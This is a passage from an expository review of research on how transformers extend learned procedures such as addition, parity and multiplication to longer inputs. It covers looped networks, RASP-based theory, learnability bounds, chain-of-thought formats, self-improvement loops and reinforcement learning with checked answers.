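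The evidence for "universal" is weaker. Hou and colleagues generated ten random Turing machines and trained models to predict a single step of each. The models did this almost perfectly on tapes two to three times longer than those in training, but the team didn't have them run the machines for many steps. Accuracy on single steps may not carry over to longer runs. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) trained five kinds of network, including transformers, to predict single steps of binary multiplication. All five fitted the single steps perfectly, but failed on numbers longer than those in training when Wei applied them repeatedly to their own output.

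Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, criticize Hou's experiments for a different reason. The training text spells out the machine's changes of state, so the model only has to memorize an algorithm, not work one out. This is a good reason not to say the model discovered an algorithm, but it matters less for whether a model can keep executing an algorithm that its training data spell out.

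### Running the same layers again

A scratchpad gives a model more steps by making it write more. Recurrent and looped networks add steps without writing by passing their internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so they can make more passes on longer problems.

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks to compute the running parity of 32-bit strings. With about as many passes as in training, the networks got only 25% to 35% of 40-bit strings right. With more passes they got over 90%, while ordinary networks of similar or greater depth did far worse. The outputs settled from the start of the string to the end, much as in a simple left-to-right procedure. Other networks, trained to solve 9 × 9 mazes, solved about half of the 13 × 13 test mazes, and more than 70% with five additional passes.

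Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, used the same idea in transformers. Binary addition shows why a loop can be enough. In each pass, one can add every column without carrying and record the carries separately, one place to the left. The next pass treats those two rows as a new sum. For 3 + 1, or 11 + 01 in binary:

| Pass | Column sums without carries | Carries |
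|---|---|---|
| Start (the two numbers) | 011 | 001 |
| 1 | 010 | 010 |
| 2 | 000 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 000 |

The result is 100, which is 4. Numbers with $n$ binary digits need at most $n + 1$ passes of this one operation.

Fan and colleagues trained their models using only the final answer and the number of passes for each length, without the intermediate rows. Since the same layers have to finish one problem in three passes and a slightly longer one in four, training favours passes that each make a similar amount of progress. The model also gets the original input again in every pass, which keeps the problem available throughout. McLeish and colleagues found that loops and repeated input also helped Abacus models, raising average accuracy on sums beyond the training range, up to 100 digits, from 92.9% to 99.1%.

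*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examined what such models compute. In its main task, a model follows a chain of relations from one entity to another, such as from a person to an employer to the employer's city. The training examples used chains of up to 11 relations and gave only the final answers.

In one model, the position that produces the answer held the current entity, and its attention moved one relation further along with each pass. The researchers could read the correct intermediate entity from that position on chains of 14 relations as well. When they replaced the internal state at that position with one from another problem, the model usually applied the next relation to the other problem's entity. The replacement also had this effect at steps beyond the training range, which is strong evidence that the model had learned a reusable step, and a way of moving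 from one step to the next, without being shown the steps.

The procedure didn't extend indefinitely. On much longer chains, the models' internal signals of progress deteriorated. The models rarely corrected their own errors, so mistakes compounded. Liang and colleagues also found that the model could answer longer problems correctly without representing every intermediate state, so a correct answer beyond the training range doesn't guarantee that the model followed the procedure faithfully.

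### Equal on short sums, different on long ones

Zhou and colleagues trained ten models on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. All ten had almost no training error and were perfect on sums within the training range. On longer sums, accuracy ranged from near-perfect at 100 digits in the best model to zero at 90 digits in the worst. The order of the training data also affected the results, though some starting weights gave good results in almost any order. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell within a single training run.

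More parameters didn't remove the variation. A model with 5 million parameters got 80% of 100-digit sums right, more than a model with 268 million did. Standard methods for discouraging overfitting helped only a little.

Accumulated slips can't explain a fall to zero. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of 40-digit sums right and makes errors at a constant rate per digit. At 100 digits its accuracy should be

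$$0.999^{100/40} \approx 0.9975.$$

For accuracy to collapse, something in the computation has to change with length.

As in the sorting experiments described earlier, the models may have learned different methods that give the same answers on every short problem. For example, one model might find the matching digit by its label, while another has learned the right distance to it for each length up to 40. Once neither makes mistakes in the training range, further training puts little pressure on either method to change.

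The runs that extended well made a different kind of error. Excluding two runs with near-zero accuracy, more than 90% of wrong answers to 100-digit sums had just one wrong digit, and carries made no clear difference. These models seem to have learned to add long numbers but occasionally get a digit wrong.

Because of this variation, the published ranges depend on how each paper summarizes its runs. The 98% at 100 digits comes from the best of ten models, so it shows that a transformer can extend that far, but not that the next training run will. McLeish and colleagues report averages over three runs and Cho and colleagues report medians, which are better guides to a typical run. A developer choosing a model has to test it on long problems, because good and bad models score alike on short ones.

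### Systems with no errors found

A few small systems have made no errors at any problem size tested. In each, training finds a small rule and a fixed mechanism applies it repeatedly.

In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a transformer with 280 parameters that evaluates logical expressions such as ((1 or 0) and (not 0)). It counts brackets to find the most deeply nested parts, replaces each with its value, and repeats until no brackets remain. The first pass turns the example into (1 and 1), and the second gives 1. The team proved that a version with hand-set weights is correct at any depth.

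They then started from random weights and trained on expressions with one or two levels of nesting. Nine of ten runs reached an exact solution. The trained models made no errors on 100 problems at each depth from 3 to 30. A version with 924 parameters did equally well on arithmetic modulo 10, which keeps only the last digit. Another, with 4,416 parameters, did equally well on nested list operations such as finding a maximum, with inputs of up to 41,000 tokens.

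The brackets alone didn't make these tasks easy. Ito and colleagues trained standard looped transformers the same way, and even those that mastered two levels failed badly at three. On logical expressions they were right 50% to 61% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

Papazov and colleagues trained agents that read one cell of a grid at a time, write a symbol and move. The agents learned by imitating recordings of an expert program, which showed what the expert read, wrote and did next but not its internal state. After training on 225 decimal sums of up to three digits, the best agent made no errors on numbers of up to 2,450 digits, the length at which the computer ran out of memory. For decimal multiplication, training used numbers of up to five digits and testing used numbers of up to 180.

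At each length, the test for decimal sums consisted of ten random problems and 100 in which each number repeats a single digit. The repeated-digit problems were included because of failures in an earlier system, the Neural GPU. It learned binary arithmetic from questions and answers alone, on numbers of up to 20 digits, and a few training runs produced models that worked on random numbers of 2,000 digits. But all of these models failed on some highly regular problems with only a few digits, so success on very long random numbers doesn't show that a system is exact. Papazov and colleagues point out that no general method can check whether two such agents would always do the same thing.

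Wei found one design that could repeat its steps reliably, a network with 321 parameters. Wei arranges the products of all pairs of bits on a two-dimensional grid, where every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. The network learns the rule for updating a cell from its neighbours. After training on steps from products of 2- to 6-bit numbers, it multiplied correctly at every length tested, up to 4,096 bits. Each of the longer lengths was tested with 50 random pairs.

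Wei's system also rounds every cell to a whole number after each step, which removes small errors before they can grow. The model by Ito and colleagues gets similar protection from discrete symbols. Looped transformers normally pass on approximate values, which may be one reason their internal signals deteriorate over many passes.

None of these systems would be easy to build into a general language model. The bracket evaluator can't parse a sentence without brackets, and it doesn't handle long addition with carries. Wei's grid is specific to multiplication. Abacus embeddings look more practical because they apply only to digits and work alongside encodings such as RoPE, but McLeish and colleagues didn't test them on ordinary language.

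### Did the models learn the procedures?

The designers supplied a different part of the procedure in each case:

| Method | Trained up to | Tested successfully up to | Supplied by the designers | Left to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints | 40 digits | 100 digits (best run) | Digit order, column labels | Adding columns, using the labels |
| Position coupling | Ten 10-digit numbers | Thirty 30-digit numbers | Running totals, two sets of labels | Finding and adding the right digits |
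| Turing programs | 50 digits | 100 digits | Every line of the working | Copying and editing lines |
| Looped relation model | 11 relations | 14 relations | Number of passes | Tracking the entity, choosing the next relation |
| Bracket evaluator | 2 levels | 30 levels | Search for the deepest part, stopping rule | Role of each symbol, value of each operation |
| Grid agent | 3 digits | 2,450 digits | Grid, expert recordings | When to write and move |
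| Multiplication grid | 6 bits | 4,096 bits | Layout, correct single steps, rounding | Update rule for one cell |

The longest extensions come from systems with a lot of built-in structure, but how far a method extends seems to depend more on how much text the model has to search at each step than on how much help it gets. Turing programs spell out the entire working, yet they extend only to twice the training length. The model still has to copy lines that get longer as the numbers do, whereas the grid agent sees one cell at a time at any length.

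If learning a procedure means acquiring its steps from short examples and then carrying them out on much longer problems, these systems have learned one. One could object that the models learned very little because their designers had already solved the difficult part, and this is largely true of the bracket evaluator and the multiplication grid. But children also learn column addition from a teacher who shows them how to line up the digits, and we still say they can add.

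There is less evidence on whether a model can work out for itself how to organize a procedure, which is a harder test. The looped models of Liang and colleagues found their own way to store a result and move to the next step, but they became unreliable on long chains. The Neural GPU needed neither worked steps nor column labels, but it was unreliable even on some short problems. All the systems that extended a hundredfold or more without a known error relied on designers who already knew a correct procedure. Designers could not provide column labels or expert working for a task that nobody knows how to break into steps.

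## Can theory predict which procedures will extend?

Some procedures, such as counting from one number to another, extend without column labels, loops or other help. In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou and colleagues at Apple trained small transformers on counts of up to 50 numbers, and the models counted almost perfectly through 100. Models trained the same way on parity or ordinary addition did not extend at all, in any of 20 runs at each training length up to 45. The paper proposes a way to predict which tasks will extend before training a model.

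### Short programs for transformers

The proposal uses RASP, a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. Each line corresponds to roughly one layer. A line can either apply the same rule to every token or, like attention, find earlier positions that meet a condition and combine their contents. RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

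Zhou and colleagues restricted RASP to a "learnable" version, RASP-L. Its numbers are small integers, and its programs can compare two positions or move to the next one, but can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the prompt. They conjectured that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy will tend to keep solving a task on longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves it at every length. The conjecture also requires training data varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

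Counting meets these conditions. Given "2 5 >", the model has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and a stop marker. A short program can produce each token:

1. Find the start marker and read the two numbers after it, $a$ and $b$.
2. Look at the latest token. If it is ">", write $a$. If it is $b$, stop.
3. Otherwise, write the latest token plus one.

None of these steps depends on how long the count is. The training counts also started and ended at random points between 0 and 155, so training covered adding one to large numbers as well as small ones. When all the training sequences had the same length, the procedure didn't extend.

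Copying a list is similar if every symbol is different. After writing c, the model finds the c in the original list and writes whatever followed it. Models trained on lists of up to 40 symbols copied lists of 50 perfectly. But if the list contains only a's and b's, the last symbol written appears in many places, sometimes followed by a and sometimes by b, so the model has to keep track of its exact position. The models failed completely on longer lists of this kind.

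Parity doesn't fit, because flipping a running answer at every 1 requires a loop. Without a chain of thought, a transformer has to work from the total number of 1s instead, and that method failed on unfamiliar totals in Anil and colleagues' experiments.

The conjecture also led to predictions about scratchpads. Zhou and colleagues gave the parity models labelled bits and had them write the running answer at each 1, so that each token needed only a short program. All the models trained on up to 45 bits then solved 50-bit problems perfectly. The team also added a scratchpad to the task of naming the most frequent symbol in a list, which has a short RASP-L program without written steps. This scratchpad listed how often each symbol occurred, as a person might do, and it made the final answers worse on longer lists. Attention can compare frequencies easily, but converting them into written numbers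 adds work.

The requirement for varied data also explains why models that wrote the leading digit first failed on long carry chains. When trained on an even mix of short and long chains, these models generalized to those sums as well.

These successes are good evidence that program length captures something important. But the conjecture doesn't specify how short a program has to be or how far a model will extend, and finding the shortest program that fits a training set is probably intractable. RASP-L also lacked a complete formal definition, so it was hard to prove that a task had no RASP-L program.

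### Counting programs and an ideal learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced RASP-L with a precisely defined language called C-RASP. Its programs count how many positions so far meet some condition, add or subtract these counts, and compare them. For instance, a string of brackets is balanced if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the two totals are equal at the end. A C-RASP program can check this with a few counts, however long the string is.

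Parity has no C-RASP program. Strings made only of 1s show roughly why. A comparison such as "at least five 1s" changes from false to true once as the string grows, and a program has a fixed number of comparisons, so its answer can change only a limited number of times. The correct answer changes with every added 1. Labelling positions alternately odd and even would solve this special case, but it fails when the string also contains 0s, because a bit's position no longer shows how many 1s came before it.

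Huang and colleagues then proved a theorem about an idealized learner. For each context length $n$, the learner picks a nearly simplest transformer among those that give the right output on every input of length up to $n/2$. The measure of simplicity includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the amount of attention that depends on distance. If the task has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformer is correct on every input of length up to $n$, for all sufficiently large $n$.

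The proof works by elimination. The simplicity measure leaves only finitely many algorithms for the learner to choose from. Each wrong algorithm gives a wrong output at some input length, and the learner rejects it once the training inputs are that long, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

Ordinary training differs from this in several ways:

| Assumption in the theorem | Ordinary training |
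|---|---|
| The learner sees every input up to length $n/2$ | The model sees a sample |
| It fits all of them exactly | Some error usually remains |
| It picks a nearly simplest model by a stated measure | Gradient descent changes the weights step by step, with no guarantee of finding such a model |
| Position affects the computation only through relative distance | Models can learn different behaviour at different positions |
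| Models have learned position labels or none, and start from scratch | Large language models mostly use other encodings and have pretraining |
| Training length can grow without limit | Training stops at some fixed length |

For a task with a C-RASP program, the theorem gives a reason to expect that a model trained on long enough examples will succeed on longer ones. It doesn't give the required length or guarantee that a particular training run will succeed. It also doesn't rule out success at twice the training length for a task without such a program. Concluding that the learner must sometimes fail requires test lengths that can grow much faster than training lengths.

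Huang and colleagues also proved that the idealized transformers in their theorem can't copy arbitrary strings or add arbitrarily long numbers, because too little information about the first half of an input is available in the second. In a C-RASP program, that information is essentially a fixed number of counts. A count up to 1,000 takes about ten bits, while an arbitrary string of 1,000 zeros and ones takes 1,000 bits. This doesn't conflict with the models that added 100-digit numbers, since those had column labels or special positional encodings, which change the problem.

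The theory predicted experimental results well despite its assumptions. The team trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. Of 17 simple pattern-recognition tasks, 13 had C-RASP programs, and the models extended to the longer inputs on those. The team proved that the other four had no such program, and the models failed to extend on them. One of the four only requires checking whether the last symbol other than e is a b. This is trivial for a procedure that reads from left to right, but it can't be determined from counts of the symbols. The team chose training settings partly by their performance on lengths up to 100, so the results reflect what well-tuned models can do more than how typical ones perform.

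### Modulo 100 and modulo 101

Two tasks can look almost identical and still differ in how much of the input matters. Addition modulo 100 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 100. This is just the last two digits of the sum, so all the earlier digits are irrelevant:

$$11234 + 15678 \;\to\; 34 + 78 = 112 \;\to\; 12.$$

Modulo 101, the same sum leaves a remainder of 46, and every digit can affect the answer. Because 100 is one less than 101, the pairs of digits in the full sum, 26912, are alternately added and subtracted, starting from the right. This gives 12 − 69 + 2 = −55, and adding 101 gives 46. Using only the last two digits of each number would wrongly give 112 − 101 = 11.

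In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that transformers trained on addition modulo 100 were perfect on numbers longer than those in training, with either absolute or relative positional encoding. Transformers trained on addition modulo 101 generalized much less well, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between 101 and the base-10 digits.

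The task modulo 101 also resembles parity. Both involve a total that grows with the input and wraps around, every 101 for this task and every 2 for parity. Modulo 100, the answer depends on the same four digits whether the numbers have three digits or a million. A perfect score on million-digit problems modulo 100 therefore shows that the model ignores irrelevant digits, but not that it can carry out a long procedure.

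### How long do the training examples have to be?

Suppose a learner knows that the right rule belongs to some class and can see every example up to a chosen length. How long must the examples be to leave only one possible rule? Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, illustrate this with two-state automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time and remember only which of two states they are in. Seeing every example of up to two symbols is enough to identify such a machine. For instance, if it accepts the empty string, a, aa and bb but rejects b, ab and ba, it must accept exactly the strings with an even number of b's.

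This is parity, learned from seven examples, but only because the learner considers nothing except two-state machines.

For a class of rules, let $f(c)$ be the smallest length that is enough to tell apart any two different rules of size at most $c$:

$$f(c) = \max_{\substack{R \neq R' \\ \text{size} \le c}} \; \bigl(\text{length of the shortest input on which } R \text{ and } R' \text{ differ}\bigr).$$

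A learner given $f(c)$ could collect all the examples up to that length and find a rule correct at every length. For C-RASP, $f(c)$ always exists, because there are only finitely many programs of a given size. But Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute it, or even an upper limit on it, for every $c$. This is true even of programs that nest one count inside another.

The proof uses equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. For any such equation, one can write a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if it encodes a solution. For example, to encode $x \cdot y = z$, a string has $x$ symbols of one kind, followed by $y$ blocks that each contain $x$ symbols of a second kind, with $z$ symbols of the second kind in total. The program only has to compare counts to check the blocks. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string. If someone could compute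 $f(c)$, they could test every string up to that length and find out whether the equation has a solution. Mathematicians proved decades ago that no algorithm can determine this for all such equations.

The shortest accepted string can also be extremely long. In the team's example, $x^4 + y^4 + z^4 = w^4$, one solution is $x = 95{,}800$, $y = 217{,}519$, $z = 414{,}560$ and $w = 422{,}481$, and a string that encodes it has more than a million symbols. A learner that had seen only rejected strings couldn't determine whether an accepted one came later.

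The result depends on the class of rules:

| Class | Length of examples needed |
|---|---|
| C-RASP with one level of counting and constants up to $T$ | At most about $T^2$ |
| A restricted form with two levels and $K$ attention heads | At most about $T$ to a power proportional to $K$ |
| C-RASP with two or more levels | Finite, but with no computable limit |
| C-RASP with only positive coefficients | Exponential in program size |

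Chen, Ma and Li had proved the first two results in 2025. The third also applies to transformers with two or more layers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention. The fourth applies to transformers that also round inside attention, and Yang and colleagues showed that an exponential length is sometimes unavoidable. This is because a rule like "exactly one million a's" takes only a few digits to write down but matches the rule "never accept" on every string shorter than a million symbols.

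Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, did find finite limits for certain one- and two-layer transformers. Their proof matches a long input with a shorter one on which the model gives nearly the same output. In the two-layer case, the limit can grow exponentially with the size of the attention weights. The two results are compatible because C-RASP programs depend on comparisons whose result can flip when a count changes slightly, and the transformers in this paper can't change their output that abruptly.

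The impossibility result rules out a general guarantee for real models, because nobody can compute from the size of an arbitrary transformer of this kind how long the examples must be, even with unlimited data and perfect training. The result has little bearing on any one task, though, because the programs that make $f(c)$ so large encode equations that nobody would train a model to solve. Yang and colleagues suggest that the need for extremely long examples may be one reason trained transformers eventually fail as inputs grow. That is possible, but the proof isn't evidence that this caused any particular failure.

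### A few long examples or many short ones

Bounded parity shows how a task can have a C-RASP program and still be hard to extend. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, studied strings with an even number of a's and at most $2k$ of them. A program can list the allowed totals (0, 2, 4 and so on up to $2k$), so Huang's theorem applies for every $k$. But the length of that program grows in proportion to $k$, whereas a program for the rule "more than $k$ a's" only needs to include the digits of $k$.

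Zetzsche and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed is at most exponential in the length of the program. For the simple threshold, this means the number grows at most as some power of $k$. For bounded parity, it could be exponential in $k$, although the proof doesn't show that so many examples are necessary.

In their experiments, transformers got at least 93.8% of threshold problems right at two to three times the training length, for every $k$ up to 64. On bounded parity, accuracy was almost perfect at $k = 2$ but fell to 84.2% at $k = 8$ and 74.2% at $k = 64$. From $k = 16$ on, the models also made mistakes within the training range, so some of the decline was a failure to learn the task. The scores may also overstate the models' ability, since a model can reject a string with far too many a's without working out whether their number is even.

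The length of the examples can matter more than their number. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, considered transformers with fixed precision and no positional encoding. They bounded the error on long inputs, up to a small constant factor, by

$$\frac{B}{N \cdot a(K)},$$

where $N$ is the number of training strings, $K$ is their maximum length and $B$ depends mainly on the size of the models. The remaining term, $a(K)$, is a lower limit on the chance that a random string of length $K$ is long enough to reveal how the rule behaves on all longer ones. It is zero below some critical length, so extra short examples give no guarantee however many there are.

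$a(K)$ grows very quickly just above the critical length. With two symbols and a critical length of 20, $a(K)$ is about one in a million at length 20 and 56% at length 40. Doubling the length of the examples can therefore strengthen the guarantee as much as using half a million times as many examples.

For example, one of the team's test tasks requires the model to report whether all 15 letters of a small alphabet have appeared. Only about three in a million random 15-letter strings contain every letter, but over 90% of random 75-letter strings do. In the experiments, training on longer strings often gave better results than training on more short ones with the same total amount of text.

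Henry and colleagues analysed idealized learners, including one that draws random weights until it finds a set that fits all the examples. The constants in their bounds are too large to give a usable training length for a real model, so the practical lesson is only that somewhat longer examples may help a model extend a procedure when more examples of the same length don't.

### What a chain of thought can add

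A transformer can in principle carry out any algorithm if its chain of thought has unlimited length, but that doesn't mean it can learn to do so from short examples. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) applies the C-RASP theory to models that write intermediate steps.

Their negative result concerns models with a finite alphabet, meaning a fixed set of symbols for the input and the steps. If a C-RASP program can produce the whole chain of thought for a yes-or-no problem, however long that chain is, then the problem belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. These circuits use gates that count their inputs, and the number of gates grows only moderately with the input.

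As before, a program can carry forward only a small, fixed number of counts. The whole chain of thought depends on the input only through these counts, which have relatively few combinations of values. A circuit can therefore compute the counts and look up the final answer in a table, without going through the steps.

Parity is in TC⁰, and a chain of thought in the right format can make a model's parity procedure extend to longer inputs. For 1101, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd" and then repeats the last word as its answer. It stops alternating when it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. Deciding when to stop only requires comparing two counts, so the model never has to find a particular bit, which was the difficulty for the parity models of Anil and colleagues.

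Other tasks, such as evaluating nested logical formulas or tracking the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements, are probably outside TC⁰. If they are, the ideal learner with a finite alphabet must fail on them for some choice of longer test lengths. A real model might still solve problems twice as long as those in training. The theorem also doesn't settle whether a different positional encoding would help, although Kraus and colleagues cite work suggesting that common ones such as RoPE have the same limit.

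The situation changes if the number of available symbols can grow with the problem. Kraus and colleagues give each cell of a Turing machine's tape its own label, called a signpost, so that a model can refer to the cell by its label instead of its position. Signposts work like the index hints used for addition.

The model still has to work out what the cell contains now, but C-RASP can't find the latest of several entries. So the chain of thought records the old value along with each change, which lets the model determine the current value by counting. Suppose the entries for one cell are 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. There are two changes to 1 and one change away from it, so the cell must contain 1.

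Kraus and colleagues used these two devices to prove that the ideal learner can extend any procedure a Turing machine can carry out. The chain of thought grows only in proportion to the machine's running time and the length of the input. A real model needs only enough signposts to cover its context window, and training can start the labels at random points, as with index hints. But the proof doesn't show that gradient descent will find the right algorithm. Someone also has to express the task as changes to labelled cells, which Kraus and colleagues acknowledge can be difficult for real-world problems.

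They tested the idea on transformers with 25 million parameters, trained from scratch on problems of length up to 30 or 50. On parity, models using the counting format extended reliably to twice the training length, while those using a simpler chain of thought failed. Signposts clearly helped with logical formulas. On rearrangements of five objects, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding a record of changes improved the results. These figures come from the best three runs for each format, chosen partly for their performance on longer problems, so an average run would probably do worse.

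Kraus and colleagues also tried the formats on three pretrained language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, without further training. With five worked examples in the prompt, numbered signposts generally improved accuracy on formulas and rearrangements, especially on longer problems. In another test, the models read code that repeatedly changed several variables, then had to give the final values without writing any steps. They did much better when a comment beside each line gave the old and new values than when the code had no comments, though some of the gain may come from seeing each new value twice. These tests show that the formats can help pretrained models, but not that the models used the counting method from the proof.

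## Can a model extend a procedure by training on its own attempts?

Training on somewhat longer examples can help a model extend a procedure, but someone normally has to supply the correct answers to them. A model that has learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits often gets 17-digit sums right too, so its own answers could serve as the next training examples. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, built a training loop on this idea:

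1. Train a model on problems up to size $d$, with correct answers.
2. Have the model answer new problems that are slightly larger, usually by one digit or one step.
3. On harder tasks, discard answers that look wrong, without consulting the correct ones.
4. Continue training on the original data and the model's own answers, drawing half of the examples from the newest answers.
5. Raise $d$ and go back to step 2.

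The models received correct answers only in step 1. Most were ordinary transformers with 14 million parameters and no column labels, loops or positional encoding.

For addition with the units digit first, the model started with two million correct sums of up to 16 digits. Each round then added 50,000 of its own answers to sums one digit longer. It reached near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits without discarding any answers. Other tasks needed a filter:

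| Task | Correct answers up to | Extended to | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, units digit first | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying a string | 10 characters | Over 120 characters | None |
| Addition, normal digit order | 10 digits | 70 digits | Answer length |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | 10 × 10 digits | Answer length and a vote |
| Finding a path through a maze | 9 moves | 30 moves | A vote |

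After more rounds of addition or copying, the models were also over 99% accurate on a wider range of problems longer than those they had trained on, so each round could increase the difficulty by more. These larger increases cut the number of rounds needed to reach 10 × 10 digit multiplication from 41 to 19. Pretrained Llama models with one and three billion parameters extended addition faster than the small model did.

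### Wrong labels and the filters against them

The loop can also make a model worse. If some of its 17-digit answers are wrong, it trains on those errors and then makes more errors at 18 digits, which become the next training data. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. If 1% of the labels were wrong at first and that share grew by half each round, more than half would be wrong after ten rounds. When the team used no filter, addition in normal digit order collapsed this way after a few rounds.

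Models tend not to correct these errors later. When the team retested the model on 19-digit sums with wrong labels, accuracy on those sums fell over further rounds as the model memorized the mistakes, but this did not always harm its answers to other problems. The team also added artificial errors to the training data and found that the model tolerated them up to a threshold, which was higher after 20 rounds than after five. Missing digits and digits off by one did more damage than random numbers of the right length, perhaps because the first two follow patterns that a model can learn.

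Most wrong answers are too short because the model has dropped digits or skipped steps, so the length filter removes any answer much shorter than the longest one in its batch. This filter was enough to keep accuracy on normal-order addition above 98% up to 70 digits.

For multiplication, the team also trained five models from different random seeds and kept an answer only if at least four models agreed on it. On products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. Each product has many possible wrong answers, so models that make unrelated mistakes rarely agree on the same one. With both filters, accuracy on six-digit by six-digit products was nearly perfect after seven rounds, compared with 13.7% without a filter.

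Agreement doesn't catch a mistake that the models share. In the multiplication test, 6.7% of the answers that passed were wrong, so at least four separately trained models gave the same wrong answer in each of those cases. If all five models had learned the two-column shortcut described earlier, they would all answer 29000 for 19999 + 10001 instead of 30000, and the length filter would pass it because it has the right number of digits. Repeated samples from a single model are even weaker evidence, because they all come from the same weights.

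How much shared mistakes matter depends on the task. In the maze experiments, Lee and colleagues compared a vote among three models with a program that checked whether each move was possible and whether the path ended in the right place. The vote worked about as well as the program, so shared mistakes can't have been a serious problem there.

### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

A program that compares answers with the correct one can replace the vote. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A wrong answer earns no reward, even if many attempts share it. But the program usually checks only the final answer, so an attempt with wrong steps can still earn a reward if its answer is correct.

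In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) analysed when training on verifiable rewards leads a model to the right steps. In their simplified setting, training makes a step more likely if choosing it raises the chance that the final answer passes. Whether a step raises that chance can depend on how good the model already is at the other steps.

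Their example uses a model that sees a 1 or a 2, with equal probability, and then writes two digits. The checker always accepts 1, 1. It accepts 2, 2 only if the model saw a 1. So always writing 1 is a perfect method, while always writing 2 succeeds half the time. Suppose the model currently writes 1 with probability $p$ at each step. Its chances of passing are then

$$\text{first digit 1: } p, \qquad \text{first digit 2: } \frac{1-p}{2}.$$

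Starting with 1 is better only if $p$ is greater than one third. Below that, training favours 2, and the model converges to a method that is right half the time even though a perfect one was available.

Parity is hard to learn this way for another reason. If the model has to discover which bits to count, choosing one correctly helps only when all the other choices are correct too. In the version that Barzilai and colleagues studied, the advantage of a correct choice halves with each additional bit. But they proved that when each correct step improves the chance of success by a reasonable amount, the number of training updates needed grows only with the square of the number of steps.

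### From single operations to long sequences

A developer who wants a model to carry out long procedures could train it on single operations, which are easy to check, and hope that it learns to string them together. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this with data structures, the lists, trees and tables in which programs store information. An atomic task applies one operation to a structure. A compound task applies a sequence of operations, each to the result of the one before. For example, inserting 4 at position 2, deleting position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, with positions counted from zero, gives

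$$[1,2,3] \to [1,2,4,3] \to [2,4,3] \to [2,5,4,3].$$

The team used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on atomic tasks and another on compound tasks. The training tasks had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test tasks had lengths of up to 30. In a compound task, the length is both the size of the starting structure and the number of operations. An atomic task of length 30 has a large structure but only one operation.

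There were three levels of compound task:

| Level | Task | Added difficulty | Compound accuracy after atomic training | Compound accuracy after compound training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-skill chain | Repeated insertions | More steps in a row | Marginal gain | Clear gain |
| Multi-skill chain | Insertions mixed with deletions | Switching operations | Little or no gain | Clear gain |
| Branch and merge | Building a segment tree | Combining results from separate branches | Little gain, soon near zero | Much better, but falls sharply with length |

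A segment tree repeatedly splits a list in half, summarizes each piece, and combines the summaries, which might be sums. The models performed the individual operations almost perfectly, but only compound training taught them to build the tree with much success.

Transfer from compound to atomic tasks was much better than the reverse. Compound training generally maintained or improved accuracy on atomic tasks, and for mixed operations, that accuracy was about the same as after atomic training. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B showed the same asymmetry on mixed insertions and deletions.

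Both copies had the same number of training updates, but a compound problem with ten operations gives ten times as much practice as an atomic one, which favours compound training. This extra practice can't easily explain the segment-tree result, though, because the models had almost nothing left to learn about the operations.

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on errors. Let $\epsilon$ be the model's error rate on atomic tasks and $T$ the number of steps in a compound task. Under their assumptions,

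$$\text{chance of failing the compound task} \;\le\; C \cdot \epsilon, \qquad C \ge T,$$

where $C$ measures how well the atomic tasks cover the situations that arise in a long sequence. With an error rate of 0.1%, 30 steps and perfect coverage, the model fails at most 3% of the time. If some situation is ten times as common in the sequences as in atomic training, the bound is at least 30%. In a segment tree, the model sometimes has to choose which of several branches to work on next. This choice never arises in an atomic task, so there is no bound at all.

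Conversely, a model that gets the first operation wrong normally fails the whole compound task, so a low failure rate on compound tasks implies a low error rate on the kinds of operation that come first. The argument explains why atomic training can fail to transfer, but it doesn't show that transfer must fail, because a model may do far better than the bound.

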